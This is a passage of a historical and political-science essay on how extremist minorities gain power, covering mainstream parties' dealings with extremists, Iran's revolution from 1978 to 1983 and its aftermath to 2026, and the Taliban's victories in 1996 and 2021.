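Daniel Ziblatt argues in *Conservative Parties and the Birth of Democracy* (2017) that the strength of conservative organization matters most. Wealthy people have less reason to fear democracy if their party can win elections, and a well-run party can control its own radicals. Italy's Liberals were loose groups around local notables, so they needed someone else's activists. Hugenberg's radicals captured Germany's conservative party in 1928. But Belgium's Catholic Party was also badly divided in 1936. It may have survived because it could reform and call on its unions and bishops.

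In *How Democracies Die* (2018), Steven Levitsky and Ziblatt argue that established politicians let extremists in because they want to borrow the extremists' popularity and overestimate their own ability to control them. They advise such politicians to refuse alliances with extremists and, if necessary, to support an ideological opponent to keep them out. The Belgian by-election illustrates this advice almost perfectly, but the book also uses Belgium and Finland as examples, so neither country is an independent test.

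The different decisions of Italy's king and of Svinhufvud probably mattered a great deal, though weaker movements may also have been easier to refuse. Weakness partly explains the refusal in Belgium, where Rex had neither the Nazis' votes nor a private army, but Rex had a larger share of the seats than the Fascists. The Finnish rebellion had roughly 1.4 armed men per thousand people, about twice the 0.7 marchers per thousand in the march on Rome. The Fascists were stronger than these figures suggest because they already controlled many towns.

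### When exclusion helps extremists

Keeping a party out of government can also make it stronger. The party can blame everyone else for what goes wrong, and a broad coalition against it seems to confirm that the other parties are all the same. It has little reason to moderate if it will never get a share of power. Czechoslovakia banned two German nationalist parties in October 1933, and most of their members moved to a successor that soon had more members than both together. In 1935 about two thirds of the country's German minority voted for the successor. Hitler's rise in Germany was an important cause of its growth, so the ban may not have been responsible.

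Repression can endanger democracy too. Austria's government first restricted the Nazis and Communists, then eliminated all legal opposition. Capoccia found that the surviving democracies combined force with attempts to win back the extremists' followers, as Svinhufvud did with his promise to the rebels and the Belgian Catholics did with their youth groups.

Research is divided on whether acceptance moderates today's far-right parties. Joost van Spanje and Wouter van der Brug (2007) found that anti-immigration parties stayed extreme when other parties shunned them and became more moderate when other parties treated them normally. Tjitske Akkerman and Matthijs Rooduijn (2015) found no consistent moderation among the parties that others accepted. Van Spanje and Nan Dirk de Graaf (2018) found that copying a party's policies reduced its vote only if its largest mainstream rival also refused to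 work with it. Vicente Valentim (2021) found that people more readily admit to supporting radical-right parties once those parties enter parliament. This fits Kuran's account of hidden preferences and suggests that acceptance can bring existing support into the open.

Recent elections also give mixed evidence on whether keeping far-right parties out of government reduces their support. The Alternative for Germany doubled its vote to 20.8 percent in February 2025, although every other party in parliament had ruled out governing with it. In the Netherlands, the main conservative party dropped its refusal to work with Geert Wilders in 2023, and his party then came first with 37 of 150 seats. His party joined the government, brought it down within a year and fell to 26 seats in October 2025. Austria's Freedom Party lost well over half its vote after entering government in 2000, but came first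 in 2024.

So a party can lose votes by governing, as Papen and his allies expected. The Dutch and Austrian parties did not control the courts or the police, and they had to face voters again in free elections. Hitler and Mussolini had private armies, took control of the police on their first day in office, and never had to fight a free election again.

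## Iran: Khomeini's followers and their allies, 1978–1983

Giolitti and Papen each expected to use an extremist movement and then control it. Many Iranian liberals and leftists had similar expectations of Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, a cleric whom the government had exiled in 1964. In 1978 and early 1979 they joined his followers, the bazaar merchants and striking workers to bring down the Shah, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi. Over the next four years Khomeini's followers defeated the rest of the coalition. The claim about committed minorities applies only to those four years, because the crowds that overthrew the Shah were enormous.

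### Millions against the Shah

In January 1978 a newspaper insulted Khomeini, seminary students in the holy city of Qom protested, and security forces shot some of them. Shia Muslims mourn on the fortieth day after a death, so radicals held new demonstrations forty days after the shootings. The police killed more people, and radicals demonstrated again forty days later. In September soldiers fired on a crowd in Tehran and killed dozens. Strikes then spread through bazaars, offices and oil fields.

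According to Yee's (2010) review of *The Unthinkable Revolution in Iran*, the sociologist Charles Kurzman estimates that more than 10 percent of Iranians, at least 3.6 million people, marched against the Shah on 10 and 11 December 1978. Kurzman thinks revolutions hardly ever involve even 1 percent of a population. Crowd estimates are rough, but even half the estimated turnout would be five times that share.

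The Shah left the country on 16 January 1979, and Khomeini returned two weeks later. Leftist guerrillas and mutinous airmen did much of the fighting in Tehran that February. On 11 February the generals declared the army neutral, and the monarchy fell.

### Why people joined

Iran refused Kurzman a visa in 1989, so he interviewed more than a hundred Iranians in Istanbul, according to Endeavors, his university's research magazine. One had gone to a demonstration only to look, saw how many people were there and joined in. Some shopkeepers displayed Khomeini's picture because they feared that young revolutionaries would otherwise break their windows. Self-described fanatics who had pledged to die for the cause admitted running away when the security forces arrived. Kurzman concluded that most people joined when they thought the crowds were large enough to protect them and might win.

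*Can Understanding Undermine Explanation* (Kurzman 2004) cites surveys of a Dutch union movement, West German antinuclear protesters and the East German revolution of 1989. In all three, people who expected bigger crowds were more likely to protest. This fits Granovetter's threshold model, in which people join once enough others have, better than simple free-riding, which would keep people at home once a movement looked likely to win.

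But Kurzman doubts that people have fixed thresholds or preferences in a revolution. Mehdi Bazargan, a veteran liberal, still favoured a constitutional monarchy in early September 1978 and said that religious scholars could not run a government. In October he met Khomeini near Paris and proposed that the opposition contest the parliamentary elections the Shah had offered. Khomeini rejected the idea, but Bazargan supported him anyway. Kurzman thinks many Iranians changed their minds like this, whereas Kuran's theory would suggest that they were just revealing opinions they had hidden.

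Kurzman also argues that people were so confused about what others would do that no set of causes could make the revolution predictable, even in hindsight. This seems too strong. The historian Nikki Keddie had compared revolutions to hurricanes, which scientists can trace back to their beginnings even when they could not forecast them. Kurzman's evidence explains how the crowds grew, but it explains less about why they gathered around Khomeini instead of a liberal or a communist.

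Kurzman (1996), in *Structural Opportunity and Perceived Opportunity in Social-Movement Theory*, found that by several objective measures the monarchy was not vulnerable. It had lost no war, its army was intact and the United States supported it. Troops could force one group of strikers back to work, but the strikers walked out again when the troops moved on. Kurzman compares this to a run on a bank, which can't pay all its customers at once. The Shah, who had cancer, was also indecisive and unwilling to order killing on a much larger scale. The uprising itself did much to break the Iranian army, whereas the Russian army was already falling apart when the Bolsheviks acted.

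### Capturing the clergy

Khomeini's followers were a minority even among the clergy. A former seminarian told Kurzman that about 40 percent of the students in Qom were activists just before the revolution, and the share among senior clerics was probably much lower. In the 1950s the leading ayatollah, Burujirdi, had kept Khomeini under virtual house arrest.

Kurzman (1998), in *Organizational Opportunity and Social Movement Mobilization*, traces the radicals' opportunity to Burujirdi's death in 1961, after which no successor had enough authority to discipline them. The radicals founded a journal to build a national network, recruited students and encouraged thousands of religious study groups, especially among the poor. But they did not control the mosques, and many senior clerics turned protesters away in 1978 for fear of state retaliation.

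The radicals overcame this resistance by publicly pressuring the senior clerics. Seminary students marched from one ayatollah's house to the next and demanded that each speak out. In Isfahan, activists twice occupied the home of the city's senior cleric, who was 90, and a much younger ally of Khomeini wrote to tell him to receive them warmly. By November, Iran's three most eminent ayatollahs had endorsed the struggle, though at least one, Kazem Shariatmadari, was privately sceptical.

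Selznick described communists taking over unions in much the same way, but Khomeini's followers worked openly and had a mass movement behind them. According to Kurzman, the radicals gained control of most mosques only as the revolution spread, although many accounts credit the mosque network for the revolution's success. They had that control by the time they turned on their allies, and no other group had meeting places and trusted local leaders in nearly every neighbourhood.

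### What Khomeini's allies expected

Khomeini had argued in lectures in 1970 that Islamic jurists should govern. During the revolution he said little about this and talked instead about democracy and foreign domination. He said that he would retire or only give advice once the Shah had gone. Liberals and communists thought his movement was their best chance of removing the Shah, and that his own rule would be brief. A banker in 1978 called Khomeini the best hope of getting rid of "the current leeches of society" and said he supported him "for now".

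The allies underestimated Khomeini partly because clerics had no experience running ministries. Khomeini seemed to agree that clerics lacked this experience, since he chose Bazargan as prime minister. Bazargan took office in February 1979 with a cabinet of engineers, lawyers and other professionals.

### A government without weapons

In the last days of the monarchy, crowds had emptied the armouries. Local revolutionary committees, many of them based in mosques, collected guns and began to police the streets and arrest people. Revolutionary courts had generals and officials shot after trials that sometimes lasted minutes. Bazargan objected but could not stop them. He called his government a "knife without a blade", according to MERIP (1986), a journal on the Middle East, in a review of Shaul Bakhash's history of the period.

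In May 1979 Khomeini ordered the creation of the Revolutionary Guards, a force loyal to him that could counter both the regular army and the armed left. The army was in no position to object. UANI, an American group that campaigns against the Islamic Republic, says Khomeini's followers purged officers they considered disloyal and reorganized the command to give clerics oversight. Khomeini's closest clerical allies also founded the Islamic Republican Party, which worked with the committees and the Guards.

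At the end of March the government had asked voters whether Iran should become an Islamic republic, without explaining what that meant. Bazargan wanted to offer a "democratic Islamic republic", but Khomeini refused. Officially more than 98 percent voted yes. The yes and no slips were different colours, so voting no in front of a committee member took some courage, but few historians doubt that a large majority supported the republic.

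The first draft of the constitution, published in June, gave no special power to a religious jurist. Khomeini was willing to put it to a referendum with small changes. But Bazargan's government had promised an elected constitutional assembly, and liberals insisted on one. Ali Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, a founder of the party, warned them that the voters would choose fanatics. In August clerics won most of the 73 seats in the Assembly of Experts. The assembly rewrote the draft around the guardianship of the jurist, which made a senior cleric commander of the armed forces and gave him control over the judiciary. Bazargan's ministers tried to dissolve the assembly, but Khomeini overruled them.

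On 4 November 1979, after the United States had admitted the Shah for medical treatment, militant students seized the American embassy and took 66 hostages. Three days earlier Bazargan had met President Carter's national security adviser in Algiers, a meeting that now looked like treason to many Iranians. Bazargan tried to have the hostages freed, but Khomeini refused, and Bazargan resigned. The students used captured embassy papers to accuse liberals of secret dealings with the Americans. The main left-wing groups applauded, because they too considered the liberals a channel for American influence. Voters approved the new constitution a month later.

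Shariatmadari opposed the guardianship, and in December his followers briefly took control of much of the northwestern city of Tabriz. Khomeini's supporters retook the city, and the party that backed Shariatmadari dissolved. In 1982 the government put him under house arrest and stripped him of his religious rank.

### An elected president loses

Abolhassan Bani-Sadr, an economist who had been close to Khomeini in Paris, won the presidency in January 1980 with 75 percent of the vote, according to Boroujerdi and Rahimkhani. His personal following was probably smaller than his share of the vote. Khomeini had barred clerics from standing, the Islamic Republican Party's own candidate had dropped out over a question about his nationality, and many voters thought Bani-Sadr was Khomeini's choice. UANI's *The Origins of Iran's Republican Institutions* records that the authorities also disqualified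 Massoud Rajavi, leader of the Mojahedin-e Khalq, a guerrilla movement that combined Islam with Marxism.

Khomeini at first strengthened Bani-Sadr. According to Country Studies, he had the president sworn in before parliament met, against the party's wishes, and gave him Khomeini's own powers as commander-in-chief. But the party won the parliamentary elections that spring and forced Bani-Sadr to accept its candidate, Mohammad-Ali Rajai, as prime minister. Bani-Sadr also endorsed the closure of the universities, where the left was strong, which helped weaken people who might later have defended him.

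In August 1980 Bani-Sadr warned that Iraq was preparing to attack. MERIP's *The War and the Struggle for the State* (1981) quotes the party's newspaper suggesting that he was exaggerating the danger. Iraq invaded in September. Bani-Sadr spent much of his time at the front and hoped the regular army would win him a victory. Meanwhile, the Guards gained recruits, weapons and heroes from the war, growing from a few thousand men in 1979 to well over 100,000 by the mid-1980s.

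In Tehran, committee members with clubs broke up the president's rallies while the Guards and the courts arrested his allies, as UANI's *The Fall of Iran's First President* describes. On 10 June 1981 Khomeini took back command of the armed forces. The army did nothing to defend the president, though he had led it through nine months of war. On 20 June the Mojahedin brought huge crowds into the streets to support him, and the Guards shot at them. Parliament declared him incompetent the next day, with only one vote in his favour. He went into hiding and escaped to France with Rajavi.

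### The left, one group at a time

The Mojahedin now tried to destroy the government by killing its leaders. A bomb on 28 June 1981 killed more than 70 people at the headquarters of the Islamic Republican Party, including its chief, Mohammad Beheshti. Another in August killed Rajai, who had become president, and his prime minister. The government blamed both on the Mojahedin. It replaced the dead within weeks, and the courts executed thousands of Mojahedin members and sympathizers, some of them teenagers. Blankinship (2026), in *On the Nature of Revolutions*, puts political executions between 1979 and 1988 at 11,300 or more, most of them after June 1981.

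The Kurdish parties, which wanted self-rule, held out longer because they had fighters and mountainous terrain. Iran Chamber Society's *Terror and Repression* reports that the government retook the main Kurdish towns by late 1981 and much of the countryside in 1983. The larger Kurdish party then moved its headquarters to Iraq.

The Tudeh, Iran's pro-Soviet communist party, had supported the clerics throughout. Its leaders thought Khomeini's hostility to the United States mattered more than his religion and would eventually bring Iran closer to socialism. They backed him against Bazargan, Bani-Sadr and the Mojahedin. The larger part of the Fedaiyan, a Marxist guerrilla group that split over the question in 1980, did the same. The Tudeh was the most Leninist organization in Iran, and its discipline kept members behind this policy until nobody was left to help them. The government arrested its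 leaders in February 1983, partly on information from a Soviet defector, showed their confessions on television and banned the party in May.

| Rival | Main strength | Armed force | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bazargan's liberals | the cabinet | none they could rely on | resigned, November 1979 |
| Shariatmadari | religious rank and support in the northwest | local followers | party dissolved, 1980; house arrest, 1982 |
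| Bani-Sadr | 75 percent of the vote | the army, which obeyed Khomeini | removed, June 1981 |
| Mojahedin | young, committed members | urban guerrillas | crushed, 1981–82 |
| Kurdish parties | regional support | several thousand fighters | driven into the hills, then to Iraq |
| Tudeh | discipline and secret members in the army | a few officers | banned, May 1983 |

### Was Khomeini simply more popular?

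Khomeini had more public support than anyone else in 1979. Bazargan held office because Khomeini had appointed him, and Bani-Sadr owed much of his vote to his closeness to Khomeini. Neither could have won an open contest against him. One interpretation is that the moderates lost because most Iranians wanted what Khomeini wanted, and that his followers were not a minority.

But support for Khomeini did not always extend to the clerics around him or to the guardianship of the jurist, which he had avoided mentioning during the revolution. By official counts, about 20 million people voted yes to a vague question in March 1979, and about 16 million voted yes to the constitution in December. In MERIP's *Signs of Civil War* (1981), Shirin Tehrani, an Iranian socialist, said that most people had seemed to support the Islamic Republican Party until about the end of 1980. By April 1981, she thought,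 Khomeini was still widely popular but hostility to the clergy was growing. She was only one witness, and she opposed the clerics. Still, the party's opponents never could defeat it in a free election, because it disqualified, jailed or shot them.

The armed organizations do not fully explain the outcome either. The Mojahedin and the Kurds also had weapons and members who were ready to die, and they lost. The Guards had a much larger force, but they also had Khomeini, whom ordinary soldiers would obey. His importance is clearest in Bani-Sadr's fall. If Khomeini had died in early 1981, the army might well have followed President Bani-Sadr, and the Guards would have had to fight it in the middle of a war.

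Khomeini's popularity therefore probably decided the struggle in 1979, when his followers could remove a prime minister without firing on anyone. By 1981 they needed the Guards and the courts as well. It also helped them that liberals accepted the suppression of the left and most of the left welcomed the fall of the liberals. An alliance between the two would have had to include supporters of both a Western-style parliament and a Soviet one, so it might not have lasted, but nobody seriously attempted it until Bani-Sadr joined the Mojahedin in 1981.

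### From Khomeini's death to the protests of 2026

The war with Iraq ended in 1988. Khomeini died the following year, and Ali Khamenei, another founder of the Islamic Republican Party, became supreme leader. Bakhash observed in *The Seven Presidents* that the supreme leader had so far prevailed in his conflicts with elected presidents, as Khomeini had against Bani-Sadr.

Mass protests failed in 2009, 2019 and 2022. After the 2019 protests, the interior minister said that 150,000 to 200,000 people had taken part, about 0.2 percent of the population. IranWire reported two death tolls, Reuters' estimate of about 1,500 and an official's figure of 230. During the 2022 protests, Kurzman noted in Good Authority's *How would we know if we were witnessing a revolution in Iran* that the movement had no leader like Khomeini, that strikes had not reduced oil revenue and that the security forces seemed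 committed to the government. He refused to predict the outcome.

In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran for twelve days and killed several of its top commanders, and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. No uprising followed. But on 28 December merchants in Tehran protested against the fall of the currency, and the unrest spread to more than 400 cities, according to New Lines Magazine's *From Woman Life Freedom to Anyone Better Than These*. Early reports described tens of thousands of protesters, but Democracy Chronicles later relayed a report by Time that millions had come out. Citing The New York Times and NPR, it also reported that security forces shot thousands of people after the protests peaked on 8 January 2026.

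Nobody has established how many died. Tol (2026), in *Can Iran's Regime Survive This*, gave an early count of at least 28, while The SAIS Observer's *Why the Iranian Protests Didn't Topple the Regime (Yet)* (2026) referred to "tens of thousands". The government had cut off almost all internet access, which makes it harder for people to judge risks and act together (Khar Center, 2026). If Kurzman is right that Iranians joined in 1978 because they could see and hear that others were joining, the blackout was an effective way to keep people from joining these later protests.

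The killings also suggest a limit to Kurzman's comparison with a bank run. Like the Shah's forces in 1978, the Islamic Republic's forces in 2026 could not be everywhere, but they emptied the streets within days by killing on a scale that the Shah had avoided. The 1978 movement also had most of a year to grow and a general strike to support it. The New Republic's *Size, Fear, Anger, Repression, and More* mentions a rule of thumb from research on civil resistance that movements tend to win if they mobilize about 3.5 percent of the population, which in Iran is now more than three million people. The article adds that numbers alone do not bring down a government, and that who stays out of the protests matters more.

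### Who rules Iran now

President Donald Trump had promised to rescue the protesters, but the United States did not attack until 28 February 2026, after the streets had gone quiet. American and Israeli strikes killed Khamenei on the first day of the war. On 8 March a council of clerics chose his son Mojtaba to succeed him, according to ABP Live's *Who Controls Iran After Khamenei* (2026). Mojtaba has not appeared in public since. Officials say he is in hiding for his safety, and written messages still come out in his name, including one to the Guards' volunteer militia on 26 November.

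Mojtaba Khamenei still has the final say by law. Outlook India's *Who Runs Iran As Mojtaba Khamenei Continues To Rule From The Shadows* notes that decisions of the Supreme National Security Council take effect only when the leader confirms them. In November, President Masoud Pezeshkian said that Mojtaba had told officials to negotiate an end to the state of "neither war nor peace" with the United States.

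*Iran is functioning without a supreme leader*, Hindustan Times' reprint of an Economist article, instead describes six members of the council who make the main decisions together. They are believed to be Pezeshkian, the foreign minister, the chief of the general staff, the Guards' commander, a former Guards commander who is the council's secretary, and the speaker of parliament, once a Guards general. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran's New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026) had also described a collective leadership in July. Outsiders cannot check how much Mojtaba decides, but few of the men named in these accounts are clerics, and the Guards are the best represented institution.

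The change fits Hoffer's view that practical men eventually replace the fanatics. The new leadership has appointed the first intelligence minister in decades who is not a cleric. Some officials' daughters go out with their hair uncovered, and a few fashionable restaurants in Tehran serve French wine. None of this threatens the Guards' control of the country, and the government still relies on the security forces that shot protesters in January.

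## Afghanistan: the Taliban victories of 1996 and 2021

The Taliban captured Kabul in September 1996, lost it in November 2001 and captured it again in August 2021. Like Khomeini's followers, they are a clerical movement, but they took power by conquest. Many of the same men led them throughout, and their beliefs changed little. Because their commitment stayed roughly constant, comparing their victories with their defeat makes it easier to see what else affected whether they won or lost.

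### From Kandahar to Kabul, 1994–1996

Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. The communist government they had protected, under Mohammad Najibullah, survived until April 1992, a few months after Moscow stopped sending money, fuel and weapons. The rebel parties then fought each other, and their rockets wrecked much of Kabul. In the southern city of Kandahar, rival commanders divided up the streets, robbed travellers and abducted women and boys.

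In 1994 Mullah Mohammed Omar, a village cleric who had lost an eye in the war against the Soviets, gathered a few dozen religious students and former fighters near Kandahar. Thousands of recruits soon followed from madrasas, or religious schools, many of them in Pakistan, where young Afghans had grown up as refugees. They shared a training and had few ties to the warring parties. (Berman's explanation of their honesty on the trade route also starts from these schools.)

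In October 1994 the Taliban seized a border post and a large arms depot. Weeks later they freed a Pakistani truck convoy from local commanders and took Kandahar within days. The city's strongest commander told his men not to resist, and many Afghans believe he took a bribe. The Taliban removed checkpoints, collected weapons and punished robbery harshly. Many people in the south welcomed them, especially Pashtuns, the country's largest ethnic group. The Taliban usually spared commanders who yielded, and some of these commanders joined with all their men. By early 1995 the movement held about a third of the provinces, often after little fighting.

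The Taliban did less well against a real army. In March 1995 Ahmad Shah Massoud, the government's best general, drove them back from Kabul. They recovered with help from Pakistan, which supplied fuel, ammunition, advisers and more recruits because it wanted a friendly government next door and an open road to Central Asia. Massoud's government had also spent years fighting its former allies. In September 1996 the Taliban took the eastern city of Jalalabad almost unopposed. Massoud, at risk of being surrounded, withdrew to the north, and the Taliban entered Kabul that night. They never conquered the whole country, and held the main northern city, Mazar-i-Sharif, securely only from August 1998, when they massacred at least 2,000 people there, mostly from the Hazara minority.

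### Defeat in two months

After al-Qaeda attacked the United States on 11 September 2001, Omar refused to hand over its leader, Osama bin Laden. American bombing began on 7 October. A few hundred American soldiers and intelligence officers guided the aircraft, while Massoud's old coalition, the Northern Alliance, did most of the fighting on the ground. Kabul fell on 13 November and Kandahar in early December.

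Commanders who had joined the Taliban when the movement was winning now left it. *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), a report by the US Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), quotes David Barno, a retired general who commanded US forces there. He recalled that everyone changed sides overnight after 2001, and thought the same happened in 2021, when people again judged who was likely to win.

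The Taliban's core leaders escaped to Pakistan and rebuilt the movement from there. By 2006 they were waging a large insurgency, helped by resentment of corrupt officials and foreign raids.

### Soldiers on paper and in the field

At the end of April 2021 the Afghan government had more than 307,000 soldiers, police and intelligence officers on its books, according to an AFP report in Business Recorder. Jonathan Schroden, an American military analyst, estimated that about 180,000 were available to fight on a given day. UN monitors put the Taliban at 55,000 to 85,000 fighters. Schroden told Task & Purpose that the usual estimate was about 60,000 full-time fighters, give or take 20 percent, compared with 20,000 to 30,000 in 2014.

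Some officials thought the government's real strength was far lower. Commanders had long pocketed the salaries of "ghost soldiers", men on the payroll who had died, deserted or never existed. Khalid Payenda, the last finance minister, claimed that at least 80 percent of the 300,000 were ghosts. Atta Mohammad Noor, a northern strongman, guessed that the government had 50,000 to 100,000 soldiers at most.

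| Estimate for 2021 | Number | Per Taliban fighter (if 60,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Government, on paper | over 307,000 | 5.1 |
| Government, available on a given day (Schroden) | about 180,000 | 3.0 |
| Government, if 80 percent were ghosts (Payenda) | 60,000 | 1.0 |

Payenda's figure is probably too high. Former army officers told SIGAR that a computerized pay system had largely solved the problem, and when SIGAR audited 175,195 of the system's records, it found about 8,100 duplicate or invalid identity numbers, under 5 percent. But a valid record did not prove that a man was at his post, and American officials could no longer check attendance in person during the pandemic. The problem was worse among the police. The interior ministry could find only 6,000 of the 17,000 local police on its payroll, and one official reportedly learned just before the government collapsed that 700 officers were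 defending Kandahar city, not the 14,000 he had expected.

The government's advantage in money and equipment was clearer. The United States spent nearly $90 billion on the Afghan government's forces over two decades and gave them 600,000 weapons, 300 aircraft and 80,000 vehicles. The forces cost $5–6 billion a year to run, while UN monitors estimated the Taliban's annual income at between $300 million and $1.6 billion.

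The Taliban were a small minority, with about 1.5 full-time fighters per thousand Afghans. In the Asia Foundation's 2019 survey, 85 percent of respondents said they had no sympathy for the Taliban. Some respondents may have hidden their views, and interviewers could not safely reach many Taliban areas, but there is no evidence that most Afghans wanted the Taliban back in power.

### Why the army stopped working

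In February 2020 the United States and the Taliban signed an agreement in Doha, Qatar, without the Afghan government. The United States agreed to withdraw its troops and contractors. The Taliban promised not to attack them, to keep al-Qaeda from using Afghan territory against the United States, and to begin talks with the Afghan government. The United States also pressed that government to free 5,000 Taliban prisoners in exchange for 1,000 of its own people held by the Taliban. Many of the freed Taliban returned to the war, and one of them led the assault on the capital of Helmand province in July 2021.

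American airstrikes fell from 7,423 in 2019 to 1,631 in 2020, and almost half of the 2020 strikes came before the agreement. General Sami Sadat, who commanded the army in Helmand, told SIGAR that American aircraft would then attack only Taliban who were shooting from within 150 metres of a checkpoint. The Taliban could stop firing, wait for the aircraft to leave to refuel, then resume firing. They could also gather in large groups, which had been suicidal under heavier bombing. The airstrikes had protected the army but had also made enemies for the government, and their decline made life safer for many civilians under Taliban control. One resident of Wardak province said people were no longer prisoners in their homes.

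President Joe Biden announced in April 2021 that the withdrawal would go ahead, and the contractors who serviced the Afghan air force's aircraft left within weeks. The share of its Black Hawk helicopters fit to fly fell from 77 percent in the spring to 39 percent in June. Afghan mechanics could have maintained the force's older Russian-made helicopters almost unaided, but the Americans had been replacing them for political reasons. Hundreds of outposts depended on aircraft for ammunition, food and medical evacuation because the Taliban were cutting the roads, and besieged soldiers in one district in Ghazni were drinking rainwater.

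Many soldiers and police had also gone months without pay, and few felt much loyalty to President Ashraf Ghani's government. A former interior minister told SIGAR that "nobody wanted to die for Ghani". Ghani, a former academic who distrusted his own generals, changed commanders repeatedly and did not believe the Americans would leave. He kept his troops scattered across the country because abandoning outposts would look weak. He also gave little help to the northern strongmen who had resisted the Taliban in the 1990s. His national security adviser defended this as avoiding arming militias that might start another civil war, a reasonable fear after 1992.

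SIGAR's interim report called the American withdrawal "the single most important factor" in the collapse of the Afghan forces, according to VOA. CSIS's *The Reasons for the Collapse of Afghan Forces* also blames the withdrawal, but describes the Afghan state as a house of cards that had taken twenty years to build. SIGAR's witnesses had reasons to blame Washington, Ghani or each other, and the US Defense and State departments mostly refused to answer its questions. Still, the sequence of events supports the witnesses' accounts of failing supplies and air support, which anyone could observe.

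Like Ghani's government, Najibullah's was a foreign creation with many enemies, yet it outlasted the Soviet withdrawal by three years. The anthropologist Thomas Barfield credits Najibullah's leadership for this. Soviet supplies must have helped too, since his government fell soon after they ended. Ghani lacked Najibullah's skill, and his army could not keep its own aircraft flying.

### How surrender spread

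The collapse took about four months, although American officials spoke of 11 days. Schroden's *Lessons from the Collapse of Afghanistan's Security Forces* (2021) traces it through assessments of who controlled each district:

| 2021 | Taliban | Contested | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-April | 77 | 194 | 129 |
| Mid-June | 104 | 201 | 94 |
| Mid-July | 216 | 118 | 73 |

The government had been losing ground for years before that, from 217 districts in November 2017.

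The Taliban usually began by cutting the road to an outpost. Their "Invitation and Guidance Committees" then telephoned its commander or sent village elders, who warned that no reinforcements were coming. Soldiers who handed over their weapons could go home, often with some money for the journey. In May, seven outposts in Laghman province surrendered this way, and at least 120 soldiers and police left safely. The Taliban filmed such scenes and put them online. They also spread a false story that Washington had secretly agreed to give them the territory.

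An example shows why this worked. Suppose the men in an outpost care only about staying alive. If they fight, their chance of surviving is 90 percent if help arrives and 20 percent if it does not. If they surrender, it is 80 percent, because the Taliban mostly kept their promises to spare those who surrendered but later killed some former soldiers. When help is 95 percent likely, fighting gives them an 86.5 percent chance (0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 20), so they fight. When help is 50 percent likely, fighting gives them a 55 percent chance, so they surrender, even though their opinion of the Taliban has not improved.

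Each surrender also freed Taliban fighters to besiege the next outpost and made help less likely to reach it, much as each new rioter in Granovetter's model makes it easier for the next to join. Police who had made a deal sometimes left without telling the army, and the soldiers fled too because they feared a massacre. At Spin Boldak, on the Pakistani border, the Taliban used loudspeakers to tell policemen who were still fighting that their commanders had surrendered.

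The same process reached the provincial capitals in August. The first, Zaranj, fell on the 6th after its defenders fled to Iran. Aybak fell on the 9th without a shot, partly because a militia leader changed sides. On the 12th, the governor of Ghazni surrendered the city in exchange for safe passage. Within ten days of the fall of Zaranj, the Taliban held 33 of the 34 capitals. Ghani fled on 15 August, which ended the remaining plans to defend Kabul. An Afghan squadron commander who had 12 attack helicopters ready in the city told SIGAR that everyone who could fly then left the country.

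### Were the Taliban more willing to die?

Biden said that Afghan forces had lacked the will to fight, and many people concluded that the Taliban won because they were readier to die. The Taliban did have advantages in morale. They were volunteers who believed they were fighting a holy war against foreign occupiers, and they often served beside brothers and cousins. Their leader, Haibatullah Akhundzada, had a son who died as a suicide bomber. By contrast, the scholar Antonio Giustozzi told SIGAR, half jokingly, that families sent the army the son who smoked most of the time and did not want to work. The historian Carter Malkasian cites a survey of 1,657 police officers in which only 11 percent had joined specifically to fight the Taliban.

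Ángel Gómez, Scott Atran and their colleagues interviewed fighters in Iraq and also linked readiness to die with sacred values. But what fighters say about dying for a cause is an imperfect guide to which of them will hold a position without food or ammunition.

Brown University's Costs of War project estimated that the war had killed about 69,000 Afghan soldiers and police by August 2021, and about 53,000 Taliban and other opposition fighters. If the Taliban had a quarter as many men as the government, the average Taliban fighter was about three times as likely to be killed as the average soldier or police officer. That would be evidence of commitment, though nobody counted the Taliban's dead reliably, and including their many part-time fighters would reduce the difference.

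Schroden shows that many units also fought hard in the last months. In one northern district, soldiers and police held out for days until they ran out of ammunition and several hundred surrendered or were captured by the Taliban. Herat, Kandahar and Lashkar Gah fell only after weeks of fighting. In Helmand, the army's 215th Corps kept fighting for two days after Ghani fled. The commandos, the best-trained troops, fought until they were exhausted.

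The speed of the collapse surprised Schroden. In January 2021 he had predicted a slight Taliban advantage after an American withdrawal. He later thought he had given too little weight to morale and propaganda, which would have made the advantage strong or even overwhelming. The correction is fair, but it is easy to infer low morale from a defeat one already knows about. Morale also depended on the factors he had counted as material. Afghan officials said that in 2019, when American aircraft still came to its aid, the army was retaking territory with many of the same soldiers and the same corrupt commanders.

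The Taliban could also keep fighting after defeats because Pakistan gave their leaders refuge and advice, and their fighters a place to train and recover from wounds. The government's soldiers had no comparable refuge. Commitment helped keep the Taliban in the war for twenty years, but the change in 2021 was mainly among their opponents. The Taliban had been just as willing to die in 2001, when American aircraft defeated them, and in 2019, when they could not take and hold a single provincial capital.

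### Surviving the deaths of two leaders

Mullah Omar died in April 2013, and a few senior men hid his death for more than two years. When the news came out in July 2015, his deputy, Akhtar Mansour, claimed the leadership. Omar's son and brother at first refused to accept him. Some commanders formed a rival faction, and others joined the Islamic State's new Afghan branch.

Mansour won back most of his opponents within the Taliban with rewards and force. He gave Omar's relatives senior posts and made Sirajuddin Haqqani, who led a powerful network of fighters in the east, one of his deputies. His men attacked the breakaway faction and killed one of its main commanders. An American drone killed Mansour in Pakistan in May 2016. Within days the leadership council chose Akhundzada, a religious judge with no large force of his own, to succeed him. Haqqani and Omar's son Yaqoob became his deputies,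 which gave all the main armed factions a share in the new leadership.

Belief helped hold the Taliban together, because they regard obedience to their leader, the "commander of the faithful", as a religious duty. But they could still disagree about who the leader was, as they did in 2015. The movement also depended on local commanders who raised their own men and some of their own money, so killing the leader did not stop the fighting. Pakistan, where many of the leaders lived, had its own reasons to discourage a split.

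### The Taliban government in late 2026

Akhundzada rules from Kandahar with absolute authority, according to The Week's *Afghanistan five years on* (2026). The article credits the Taliban with ending decades of civil war, weakening the Islamic State's Afghan branch and replacing some lost foreign aid with revenue from better tax and customs collection. Their ban on growing opium poppies sharply reduced production but ruined many farmers. The Taliban have barred girls from secondary school and women from universities.

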